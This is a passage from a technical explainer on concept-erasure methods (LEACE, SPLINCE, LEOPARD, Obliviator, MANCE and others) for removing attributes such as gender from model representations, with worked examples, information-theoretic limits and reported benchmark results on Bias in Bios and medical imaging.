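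Both edits subtract a multiple of (1, 0), but the amounts differ. LEACE subtracts all of the first coordinate. SPLINCE subtracts only the combination of the two coordinates that is uncorrelated with the task, so the edited vectors lie on the line through (0.6, 0.8) instead of the vertical axis.

Holstege and colleagues also applied the edit to celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, representing each photograph as a vector with one number per pixel. When smiling is the concept to erase and wearing glasses is the task, the edit must make the average smiling face identical to the average unsmiling face, while keeping the difference between the average face with glasses and the average face without them the same in every pixel. Because these constraints apply to averages, they give little indication of how any single photograph will look afterwards.

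### The stretch that separation requires

An orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector, but an oblique one can. In the example, SPLINCE sends (0, 1) to (0.75, 1), which is 1.25 times as long. Samanta and colleagues prove that no linear map could do the job with less. If *r* is the cosine between the direction to delete and the direction to keep, some vector must grow by a factor of at least

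$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.6 this is 1/0.8 = 1.25, exactly the stretch that SPLINCE uses.

The task direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times (1, 0) plus 0.8 times (0, 1). The map sends (1, 0) to zero and keeps the task direction unchanged, so 0.8 times the image of (0, 1) must equal (0.6, 0.8). That vector has length 1, so the image of (0, 1) has length 1/0.8.

Samanta and colleagues also give a map that attains the bound in any number of dimensions, but it deletes everything except the chosen direction. In white data, SPLINCE has the same largest stretch and leaves all directions at right angles to both *c* and *t* unchanged. Its mean squared change is 1/(1 − *r*²), compared with 1 for LEACE. At *r* = 0.9, the largest stretch is 2.3 and the mean squared change is 5.3. At *r* = 0.99, they are 7.1 and about 50. If *r* is exactly 1 or −1, as in the toy networks with opposite features,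 no linear map meets both requirements.

Preserving the task direction only approximately helps little when it is close to the direction being removed. Samanta and colleagues' bound for approximate edits implies that if *r* = 0.99 and the edit can at most double any vector's length, complete removal must displace the task direction by at least 72% of its length.

LEACE can also lengthen vectors when the data are not white, as in the example where it sends (1, 0) to (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied it to every layer of some language models, the vectors at certain layers grew without limit and the models produced no valid output. They fixed the problem by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever LEACE alone would increase the vectors' total variance. The blend still achieves guardedness because LEACE and the projection both send *c* to zero.

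### Why a retrained classifier may not notice the difference

In the worked example, LEACE turns a vector (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (0, *x*₂), and SPLINCE turns it into (0.75*x*₂, *x*₂). SPLINCE restores the covariance with the task, but it restores none of the information that LEACE deleted, because the first number in its result is always three quarters of the second.

Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections *P* and *Q* have the same kernel, a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions after either one. The difference between a vector *x* and *Px* lies in the shared kernel, so *Qx* = *Q*(*Px*), and *Qx* can be computed from *Px*. Likewise, *Px* can be computed from *Qx*. A linear classifier can therefore assign the same scores after either projection by using different weights, and training without regularization finds the same best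 scores.

For a two-valued attribute, LEACE, SPLINCE and the projection along the difference in group averages all have the same kernel, the line through *c*, so the choice among them does not affect such a classifier. With any of the three, the classifier loses a share *r*² of the variation in the task label that the original vectors could linearly explain, where *r* is the cosine between the attribute and task directions after whitening. This share is 36% in the example.

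Regularization changes this result because it penalizes large weights, which favors signals that need only small weights. To produce the score *x*₂ after LEACE, the weights must be (0, 1), with a squared length of 1. After SPLINCE, the weights (0.48, 0.64) produce the same score with a squared length of 0.64. A regularized classifier will therefore rely more on the task signal after SPLINCE than after LEACE.

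The range also matters to a frozen program, one whose weights are not changed after the edit. Suppose it scores vectors by 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂. LEACE changes the score to 0.8*x*₂, and SPLINCE changes it to 1.25*x*₂. The covariance between score and task is 1 before the edit, 0.64 after LEACE and 1 after SPLINCE. Both edited scores rank the cases identically and correlate equally with the task, so SPLINCE helps here only if the size of the score matters, for instance because the program compares it with a fixed threshold or adds it to other signals.

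Holstege and colleagues tested the methods on Bias in Bios. In a version of the data with a strong link between gender and profession (*p* = 0.9), LEACE kept only 0.07 of the vectors' covariance with profession. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection with the same kernel, kept 0.001, and SPLINCE keeps all of it by design. They report that SPLINCE outperformed the other methods on this dataset and on WinoBias, a set of pronoun sentences about occupations. By their theorem, any advantage over LEACE for a retrained linear classifier must come from regularization rather than from extra information about profession in SPLINCE's vectors. A user who plans to train a lightly regularized classifier on plenty of data should therefore expect little benefit.

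Another approach is to lower *r* before the erasure. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) score each pair of concepts by how much worse a probe recovers one after LEACE removes the other. With a linear probe and squared error, this score is the *r*² above. They then train a transformation of the vectors that reduces the overlap between the unwanted concept and the task, and apply an existing eraser to the result. Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 21.89 points at comparable leakage. The gain suggests that the overlap in a given set of vectors is not always inherent in the concepts, though the transformation needs task labels and extra training.

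### Frozen readers inside language models

The later layers of a language model process the output of the earlier ones with fixed weights, so the choice of range should matter a great deal there. Belrose and colleagues' experiments with grammar support this. They removed part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from the input to every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Editing one layer's input changes the next layer's input, so they worked from the first layer to the last and fitted each edit to vectors that the earlier edits had altered.

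The table gives the models' loss at predicting text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| | No edit | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

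Deleting the same number of random directions hardly changed the loss (0.69 for LLaMA 7B), so the damage comes from which directions the edits remove. LEACE and SAL both remove all linear information about parts of speech from the vectors they are fitted to, and they have the same kernel when fitted to the same vectors. SAL still did much more harm, leaving LLaMA worse at predicting text than a table of token frequencies. SAL doesn't adjust for correlations between the vectors' components, but it also lacks LEACE's constant term, so the extra harm may not come entirely from its different range.

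Belrose and colleagues conclude that an experimenter who had only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on grammar. The result for Pythia 6.9B shows that LEACE can also damage a model. Small changes to the vectors at each layer can add up until the model barely works. Part of speech is also a very broad concept, and the researchers call for tests on narrower ones.

An earlier type of experiment edits only one layer at a time. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE needed to delete 17 dimensions. INLP had deleted 360 after 20 rounds, and a linear probe could still do better than guessing the most common tag. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the two methods suggest different layers as the place where BERT relies on grammar. The damage from INLP is hard to attribute to the loss of grammar because INLP also removed so much other information.

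### When protection amplifies

Holstege and colleagues applied LEACE and SPLINCE to three Llama models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The concept to erase was the gender stereotype attached to a profession, and the "task" to protect was factual gender, as in "king" and "queen". Like Limisiewicz and colleagues, they measured how strongly each one affected the model's preference between "he" and "she", though on a different scale. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

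| | Stereotype effect | Factual-gender effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

LEACE and SPLINCE reduced the effect of the stereotype almost equally well, but LEACE weakened the effect of factual gender by 23%, while SPLINCE strengthened it by 54%.

Whether this counts as preservation depends on what the user wants to preserve. SPLINCE clearly prevents debiasing from removing the information that a king is a man. But LEACE kept the model's treatment of factual gender closer to what it was before, differing from the original value by 3.57, compared with 8.56 for SPLINCE. A stronger effect is probably harmless for "king". It could do harm for words whose gender is a matter of degree, such as "rabbi" or "beard", if the model comes to associate them with a gender more strongly than the facts justify.

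SPLINCE holds covariance constant, which can itself make an effect grow. For example, a score might depend equally on stereotype and factual gender, with an effect of 1 for each, where the two have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The score's covariance with factual gender is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and a third of it comes from the stereotype. If the covariance with the stereotype must become zero while the covariance with factual gender stays at 1.5, the only solution is an effect of 2 for factual gender and −1 for the stereotype. The effect of factual gender has doubled, and among words of equal factual gender, a higher stereotype value now lowers the score instead of raising it. This may explain part of the increase in Llama, along with the stretching that the oblique projection adds.

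The growth was larger when Holstege and colleagues edited several layers, with the factual effect reaching up to 78.17. Repeated stretching is a plausible cause, since stretching by a factor of 1.25 four times gives a total factor of about 2.4. However, models rescale their vectors between layers, which may undo some of the stretching.

Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE has limits when used in middle layers. It is guaranteed to preserve the covariance only at the point of the edit. After the last layer, a single linear step turns the vector into scores for the next word, so the preserved covariance carries over to those scores. A vector from a middle layer passes through many more nonlinear steps, which may discard the preserved signal, amplify it or combine it with others. The effect of a middle-layer edit on the task therefore has to be measured at the output, and a result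 well above the original should be checked as carefully as one below it.

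## Erasure against nonlinear predictors and its information cost

LEACE and SPLINCE give men and women the same average vector, which is enough to stop linear predictors from recovering gender. A nonlinear predictor, such as a neural network, can use any other difference between the two groups. Removing every such difference usually requires changing the vectors more, and information theory limits how much other information can survive.

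### Equal averages, different patterns

Suppose women's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with each vector equally common within its group. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a small neural network can learn to compute it. Neither coordinate predicts gender by itself (this is the exclusive-or pattern), so deleting either one would hide gender and leave the other intact.

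Sometimes a linear edit can't hide a group difference without erasing everything else. Suppose women's vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and men's around a circle of radius 2, both centered on the origin. The averages are again equal, but a predictor that measures a vector's length separates the groups perfectly. Projecting the vectors onto any line through the origin leaves men's positions spread twice as widely as women's. The only linear edit that hides gender here sends every vector to zero. A nonlinear edit can divide each vector by its length, which puts everyone on one circle and keeps each vector's angle.

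Real embeddings contain a good deal of this kind of information. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) applied LEACE to vectors that 13 language models computed for the Bias in Bios biographies. A new neural probe still predicted gender with 74.3% accuracy on average, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the larger group. When the two directions along which the two groups' variances differ most were also removed, the probe still reached 68.7%.

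### How many bits can survive

Identifying one of eight equally likely words takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions. Suppose four of the words are male (king, uncle, waiter, monk) and four are female (queen, aunt, waitress, nun). Once the gender is known, two questions remain. If *X* is the original vector and *A* is the protected attribute, here gender, then *H(X)* is 3 bits and *H(X|A)*, the remaining uncertainty about the word given its gender, is 2 bits.

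Let *Z* be the edited vector. The mutual information *I(Z;X)* is the number of bits that *Z* reveals about the original, and *I(Z;A)* is the number it reveals about gender. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, build on earlier work on privacy to show that an edit with *I(Z;A)* = 0 can keep at most *H(X|A)* bits. The reason is short. If the edit works from the vector alone, then

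$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X \mid A) \le I(Z;A) + H(X \mid A)$$

The information *Z* carries about the word is the sum of its information about the word's gender and its information about which word of that gender was chosen. In the example, the second term is at most 2 bits. Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, so it keeps at most 2 of the 3 bits, and an edit that keeps 2.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits about gender.

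The erasure funnel ε(*u*) is the smallest leak possible for an edit that keeps at least *u* bits. It lies between two lines:

$$\max\{0,\; u - H(X \mid A)\} \;\le\; \varepsilon(u) \;\le\; \frac{u\, I(A;X)}{H(X)}$$

At *u* = 2.5, the bounds are 0.5 and 0.83 bits. A crude edit that returns the word unchanged five times in six, and a blank the rest of the time, leaks 0.83 bits. A better edit replaces "king" and "queen" with one shared output, does the same for the other pairs, and adds the gender in a random half of cases. It also keeps 2.5 bits but leaks only 0.5. The paper at one point gives the upper line as the minimum leak, but this example shows the true minimum can be lower.

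With two groups, the ceiling is at most 1 bit below *H(X)*, because a two-valued attribute carries at most 1 bit. The vector for a long biography carries far more than that, so the theorem does not explain why practical methods lose as much as they do. The lost bit may still matter for a particular task.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume finitely many vectors and groups, with more vectors than groups, and an edit that uses the vector but not the label. They also assume that no vector occurs in more than one group, so the original vector reveals the attribute with certainty. This holds for "king" and "queen", but a man and a woman could submit CVs with the same vector. The inequality still holds when groups share vectors, but the edits they designed to reach the ceiling depend on the groups being separate, because they treat each vector according to its group.

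### Edits that reach the limit

If the words in each group have the same set of probabilities, the edit can match each female word with a male word of equal probability and give both the same output. Each output is then equally common in both groups, so it carries no information about gender. Someone who knows both the output and the gender can recover the original word exactly.

Unequal probabilities require some randomness. Suppose men and women are equally common, two female words each have probability 1/2 within their group, and two male words have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. A one-to-one matching would make one output more common among men. The edit can instead use two outputs of probability 1/2 each:

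- Each female word gets its own output.
- The common male word goes to the first output two thirds of the time and to the second one third of the time.
- The rare male word always goes to the second output.

This is a minimum-entropy coupling, which matches word probabilities to output probabilities with the least randomness and so keeps the most information. It keeps 0.66 bits on average, while *H(X|A)* is 0.91 bits.

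In this example, a third output is enough to reach the limit, although Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues write that this limit cannot be reached when the groups' probabilities differ. The outputs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The edit maps one female word to the first output and the other at random to the second or third. It splits the common male word between the first and second outputs and maps the rare one to the third. Each output is then equally common in both groups, and anyone who knows the gender can again recover the word, so the edit keeps all 0.91 bits.

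Finding the best coupling exactly is computationally intractable for larger problems, so the researchers use a greedy method that comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum. They also search for a good set of output probabilities, but using one group's probabilities often worked better.

Keeping most of the bits does not guarantee that similar inputs still have similar vectors, because bit counts don't measure meaning. Matching "king" with "nun" keeps 2 bits, the same as matching "king" with "queen", but the output would then mix royalty with religion. Suppose every biography in a collection has its own vector, and an edit leaves the women's vectors alone but gives each man's biography the vector of a randomly chosen woman. The edit would keep nearly all the bits, but a program that later used the vectors could learn nothing useful about the men.

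On synthetic data whose groups had matching probabilities, the edit reached the limit. For gender in GloVe vectors and religion in OpenAI embeddings of online comments, the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from samples. They measured utility by how well a neural network could reconstruct the original vectors. Their edit leaked less than the other nonlinear methods they tested and kept about as much information.

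### FaRM and LEOPARD

FaRM, short for Fairness-aware Rate Maximization, trains a neural network to scatter the vectors within each group. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, measure the scatter with the rate-distortion function, which estimates how many bits per vector it takes to describe a set of vectors to within a precision *ε*:

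$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\,\hat\Sigma\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions and Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix. For two-dimensional vectors of length 1 and a precision of 0.5, *R* is 1.6 bits if the vectors all lie along one line and 2.3 bits if they spread evenly in all directions. FaRM maximizes the sum of *R* for all vectors together and the average *R* within the groups, while holding every vector at the same length. If men's and women's vectors both fill the whole sphere, they should be hard to tell apart. Another version, for users with a particular task, trains the network on that task and keeps the total spread small, which pushes the groups into the same compact space.

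The objective never compares the groups directly. Suppose the vectors for women lie at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° on a circle, and those for men lie halfway between them. Both groups are spread as evenly as possible, so both get the highest score, yet a nonlinear predictor can still separate them. Spreading the vectors also pushes apart those that were close together for good reasons, such as the vectors for two nurses.

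LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, does compare the groups. It searches for an orthogonal projection after which men's and women's vectors have the same distribution. Its measure of the difference, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses a similarity score *k* that is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward zero with distance:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{women}, \text{women}) + \overline{k}(\text{men}, \text{men}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{women}, \text{men})$$

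Each bar denotes an average over pairs. In the exclusive-or example, with *k* = exp(−distance²/4), the discrepancy is 0.40. Projecting onto the first coordinate reduces it to zero, so LEOPARD could find the right edit in that example. LEOPARD would fail on the two circles, as would any other projection.

The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, out of 768 in the case of the BERT vectors for Bias in Bios. Applying an orthogonal version of LEACE first gives the best results, because matching distributions removed strong linear signals poorly.

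LEOPARD's advantage over FaRM depends on the data. On GloVe vectors, LEOPARD preserved more of each word's neighbourhood (an overlap of 76%, compared with 67% for FaRM and 50% expected by chance) at a similar level of erasure. On tweets, where the protected attribute was race, inferred from dialect, FaRM removed more information about race and kept more about sentiment. Race could be predicted with 53.7% accuracy after FaRM and 57.2% after LEOPARD, and sentiment with 73.9% and 70.2%. LEOPARD probably did worse here because it erases with a projection, which has to delete many dimensions to hide a nonlinear pattern.

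### Obliviator

Obliviator measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which extends covariance to nonlinear relationships. HSIC sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the vector and functions of the attribute. In the exclusive-or example, it would detect the attribute's covariance with the product of the coordinates. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent.

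Akbari and colleagues found that trying to reach zero in one step is likely to give a poor result, so Obliviator works in rounds:

1. Train a neural network to lower the HSIC between its output and gender, while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original vectors high. If profession labels are available, it also keeps the dependence on profession high.
2. Among functions of the output that have no covariance with gender, find those that depend most on the information to be kept, and use their values as the new vectors.
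3. Repeat until the gender probe is close to chance.

The second step makes useful information easier to detect in the next round, so the network is less likely to discard it. Earlier kernel methods also mapped the vectors into a space of nonlinear functions, but they then applied a linear edit there, so a predictor that is nonlinear in that space could still recover the attribute.

Obliviator reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to chance in Akbari and colleagues' own tests on Bias in Bios. The best earlier method left it 8 points above chance for ordinary BERT vectors and 14 points above for vectors from BERT fine-tuned to predict professions.

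### Reconstruction plus independence

A simpler method from October 2026 removes gender the same way Obliviator does but preserves other information differently. Simai and colleagues train an encoder that turns each vector into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder that reconstructs the original vector from the code and the person's gender label. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between code and gender. Because the decoder receives the gender label, the code does not need to contain gender.

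For a code that is independent of the attribute, they prove that

$$I(Z;X) = H(X \mid A) - H(X \mid Z, A)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the original vector given both the code and the label. Perfect reconstruction makes it zero, so the code reaches the same limit of *H(X|A)* bits. Keeping a high HSIC with the original vectors, as Obliviator does, does not guarantee this, because rescaling the vectors can change HSIC without any loss of information.

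Both conditions can hold exactly only if each vector combines the attribute with other content that is independent of it. Biographies do not fit this assumption because occupation is related to gender. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually strengthened the link between the attribute and one of three content variables. That variable became gradually harder to recover, while the two unrelated variables remained almost perfectly recoverable and the attribute stayed hidden throughout.

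Perfect reconstruction does not determine which inputs share a code either. In the example of eight equally likely words, a code shared by "king" and "nun" satisfies both conditions, since the decoder can use the gender label to choose between them. Simai and colleagues need a further assumption that rules out such interchangeable content to guarantee that changing the label would turn "king" into "queen". Neural networks tend to learn smooth mappings, which probably favors sensible pairs like "king" and "queen".

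The table compares the methods on BERT vectors from the Bias in Bios dataset. Always guessing "man" gives a gender accuracy of about 54%. KRaM is a kernel version of FaRM.

| | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.4% | 80.0% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | same |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | same |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | same |
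| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | same |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | same |
| Encoder–decoder | about 56% | about 74% | same |

The encoder–decoder loses about 6 points of profession accuracy, while the other methods lose between 14 and 29. It does this without profession labels, so there is less reason to suspect that it keeps profession information at the expense of everything else. Three other kinds of nonlinear predictor recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, so the gender result does not depend on one type of probe.

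The codes are not fully independent of the attribute, however. Simai and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the codes for two sets of tweets still depended on race. With samples of 1,000 tweets, they detected no dependence in any of 20 trials. With 5,000, they detected it in 13 trials for one dataset and 10 for the other, when chance alone would produce about one false positive. Someone with enough data could therefore learn a little about race from the codes.

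Small reconstruction errors can also greatly affect a program with fixed weights. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final internal vectors of the language model Qwen2.5-7B with decoded ones, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Reconstructing the vectors without changing any attribute did similar damage. They got usable text by adding only the difference between two decoded versions to the original vector, but this steers the model's output without erasing the attribute from the vector.

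### MANCE and locally supported edits

Real vectors occupy only part of the space available to them. Avitan and colleagues argue that an edit does less damage if it stays in that part. Their method, MANCE, repeats the following steps 60 times:

1. Use a neural probe to find the direction in which a small change to the vector would most affect the gender prediction. Train a new probe every eight rounds.
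2. Find the unedited vectors closest to the current one, and use principal component analysis to find the main directions along which they differ from one another.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these local directions, giving more weight to those with more variation.
4. Move the vector along the result by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

If nearby vectors differ only in their first coordinate and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8), MANCE uses only (0.6, 0) for the edit. Changing the second coordinate might hide gender faster, but it would produce a vector unlike any the model computes for real text. The fullest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. Unlike Obliviator, MANCE returns vectors of the original size, so a user can put them back into the model. Editing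 a new vector requires the stored originals, because MANCE has to find the new vector's neighbours among them.

For gender in Bias in Bios, the researchers measured how close each method could bring a probe's accuracy to chance without losing more than a fixed amount of profession accuracy. They considered a probe to be at chance if its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the larger gender group's share.

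| Allowed loss of profession accuracy | MANCE++ at chance | Obliviator at chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 of 13 models | 0 of 13 |
| 5 points | 12 of 13 models | 0 of 13 |

To test whether the local directions matter, Avitan and colleagues also ran a version that follows the probe's direction without restricting it to them. Over 39 combinations of model and concept, the concept could still be predicted at 6 to 10 points above chance on average, compared with 0 to 1.6 for MANCE++. The unrestricted version also uses one step size for all vectors instead of adapting it to each neighbourhood, so some of MANCE++'s advantage may come from taking smaller steps in crowded regions.

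### How comparable the results are

Both groups of results in the Bias in Bios table use unmodified BERT vectors and nearly the same biographies. The figures for FaRM and KRaM come from LEOPARD's developers, who reimplemented both methods and used a standard neural probe. Simai and colleagues gave every method a harder test, training a deeper probe three times for each edit and reporting the highest gender accuracy. They also reported the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run would give somewhat worse results.

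Whether FaRM or LEOPARD hides gender better also depends on the measure. LEOPARD has the lower gender accuracy, which indicates better hiding, but FaRM has the longer description length for the gender labels (237,000 bits, compared with 192,000 for LEOPARD with 150 dimensions), which also indicates better hiding.

The comparison between MANCE++ and Obliviator is less secure. Avitan and colleagues used fixed settings for every model and trained on only 7,200 biographies, too few for Obliviator to estimate nonlinear dependence easily. Fitting Obliviator took under half a minute, compared with about eight minutes for MANCE, so a longer run might have done better. The paper's tables also conflict on how often Obliviator stayed within a one-point loss, with one reporting 13 of the 39 combinations and another reporting all 39.

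Obliviator's result of zero is nevertheless plausible. In Simai and colleagues' tests on the full dataset, it reduced prediction of the erased attribute to near chance only after losing around 20 points of profession accuracy, far more than a five-point limit allows. Their own encoder–decoder would also narrowly miss that limit. MANCE++ therefore either preserves much more information than any of these methods or was given an easier test.

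The test may have been easier to pass. The probe that measured leakage was a small network trained for at most 200 steps. After MANCE++, its accuracy matched the larger group's share almost exactly for nearly every model, as it would if the probe gave everyone the same answer. That could mean that no gender information remained, or that the probe had not trained long enough to find it. For Gemma 3 12B, the probe scored exactly 53.9% after LEACE alone, although it scored about 70% on three other sizes of the same model. The researchers also used results on the test data to pick the best of the 60 rounds, which favors a method with many rounds to choose from. Running Simai and colleagues' stronger probe on MANCE's output would help show whether gender information remains.

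### Whether better models make erasure cheaper

Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator preserves more information when it edits vectors from more capable language models. They suggest that these models separate gender from occupation more cleanly. When Obliviator was given profession labels, it reduced gender prediction to chance in vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, and profession accuracy fell only slightly. They infer that the trade-off between removing gender and preserving occupation largely reflects what each model has learned, and is not necessarily inherent in the link between the two.

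Simai and colleagues' results on the same models allow a partial check. The table gives profession accuracy before and after editing. Ranges for Obliviator cover the versions with and without profession labels.

| | Gender accuracy after editing | Profession, unedited | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, encoder–decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | 56–61% | 74% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | 76% |
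| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | 81% |

Llama's figures are the highest, but gender is also easier to predict from its edited vectors, so part of the advantage comes from a weaker edit. DeepSeek and BERT are easier to compare because their final gender accuracy is nearly the same. With the encoder–decoder, DeepSeek keeps slightly higher profession accuracy than BERT, but it also started higher and lost more (about 9 points, compared with 6 or 7 for BERT). Obliviator's range of results on DeepSeek extends both above and below its range on BERT. The models also differ in vector length and in how the researchers turned a text into a single vector, so capability may not be the cause of any difference.

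Erasure did not consistently improve with model size within families either. After Avitan and colleagues applied LEACE, the neural probe recovered gender with 71% accuracy from the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested, 82% from the next and 86% from the largest. Accuracy also rose with size in Llama 3.2, from 85% to 89%, but showed no steady trend in Gemma 3. Occupation may be easier to preserve in larger models when the edit can use occupation labels, but a linear edit can also miss more of the gender information in those models.

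## When the task and the protected attribute are correlated

Most of the surgeons in the Bias in Bios data are men, so a representation that reveals who is a surgeon also reveals something about gender. Hiding gender completely therefore means hiding some information about occupation. A better model or editing method cannot avoid this loss, because it comes from the link between gender and occupation in the data. The size of the loss depends on how strong the link is and on whether the user needs to hide everything the vectors reveal about the protected attribute or only what they reveal beyond the task label.

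### A lower limit on errors

Suppose a program makes yes-or-no predictions from vectors that contain no information about gender. It then has to predict "yes" for equal shares of men and women, a condition known as demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that the error rates of such a program satisfy

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{men}} + \mathrm{Err}_{\text{women}} \;\ge\; \bigl|P(Y=1 \mid \text{man}) - P(Y=1 \mid \text{woman})\bigr|$$

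The right-hand side is the difference in base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members for whom "yes" is correct.

If "yes" is correct for 31% of men and the program predicts it for 20%, the program must be wrong about at least 11% of men. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its share of "yes" predictions. That share is the same for both groups, so their error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

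In the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. Under demographic parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 19.7 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 9.85% or more. This minimum can be split between the groups in different ways. A program that predicts a high income for 11.3% of each group could be right about every woman and wrong about 19.7% of men. One that predicts it for 31.0% of each group could be right about every man and wrong about 19.7% of women. The second program has the lower overall error rate (6.4%, compared with 13.3%) because women are only a third of the sample, but all of its errors are about women.

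If the groups' shares of "yes" predictions still differ, the minimum sum of their error rates falls by the size of that difference. Zhao and Gordon trained one network to predict income and a second to detect gender from the first network's internal vectors. With a moderate penalty for revealing gender, the difference in predictions fell from 18.9 points to 3.2, and the sum of the error rates rose only from 27.5 points to 29.5. A penalty ten times as large reduced the difference to 2.8 points and raised the sum to 36.0. The minimum for these networks is about 17 points. Their actual errors are well above it because income is hard to predict from census data, even without a penalty. The minimum therefore matters most for tasks that a program could otherwise do almost perfectly.

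In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) showed that a randomized classifier can reach the minimum, given the best possible predictor for each group.

Some methods remove more task information than the correlation requires. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a gender probe trained on correlated data can give weight to features of a person's profession, even when gender features alone would make it perfectly accurate. Projecting out the probe's direction then deletes part of the profession information. In their experiments on three text tasks and one synthetic task, INLP removed more of the task information as the correlation grew, until the task classifier did no better than chance.

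### What the task label already reveals

He and colleagues consider a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The hospital does not want to reveal which patients had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition, because that is part of their medical history. The data are 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A tube is visible in 39% of the images that show a collapsed lung and in 1% of the others.

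Classifiers are known to exploit this link. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.94 when the patient had been treated with a tube and 0.77 when not. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test data had tubes, the overall score of 0.87 hid the model's poorer performance on untreated cases, which are the dangerous ones.

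Anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can make a good guess about the tube without seeing the vectors. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) calls this imputation, and reports that several published attacks for extracting personal attributes from trained models did no better than guessing from known correlations. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024), Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues use the term "fundamental leakage" for what the task label reveals, since any representation that fully supports the task must reveal at least that much.

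The best AUROC that imputation can achieve is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|\beta|$$

where β measures the strength of the correlation. It is the share of images with a tube that show a collapsed lung (88%) minus the share of images without a tube that do (11%). Here β is 0.77, so someone who knows only the diagnosis can detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.886.

Conditional leakage is the information the vectors contain about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. To measure it, He and colleagues use a conditional AUROC, which compares each image that shows a tube only to tubeless images with the same diagnosis. Since the diagnosis can't distinguish the images in these comparisons, a score above 0.5 must come from other information in the vectors.

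### Why a representation cannot be guarded both ways

LEACE makes the covariance between the vectors and the tube label zero across all images. Linear predictors can still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis unless the covariance is also zero within each diagnosis. He et al. prove that, when the diagnosis and the tube are correlated, vectors that meet both conditions contain no linear information about the diagnosis.

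Let *q* be the share of images that show a collapsed lung. Use the subscript 1 for those images and 0 for the rest. In each set, *μ* is the average vector, *ρ* is the share of images with a tube, and *c* is the covariance between the vectors and the tube label. The proof relies on the law of total covariance, which splits a covariance into a part within the sets and a part between them:

1. The part within the sets is the weighted average of their covariances, (1 − *q*)*c*₀ + *q c*₁.
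2. The part between the sets arises because both the average vector and the share of tubes differ by diagnosis. It equals *q*(1 − *q*)(*ρ*₁ − *ρ*₀)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀).
3. Adding the parts gives the overall covariance:

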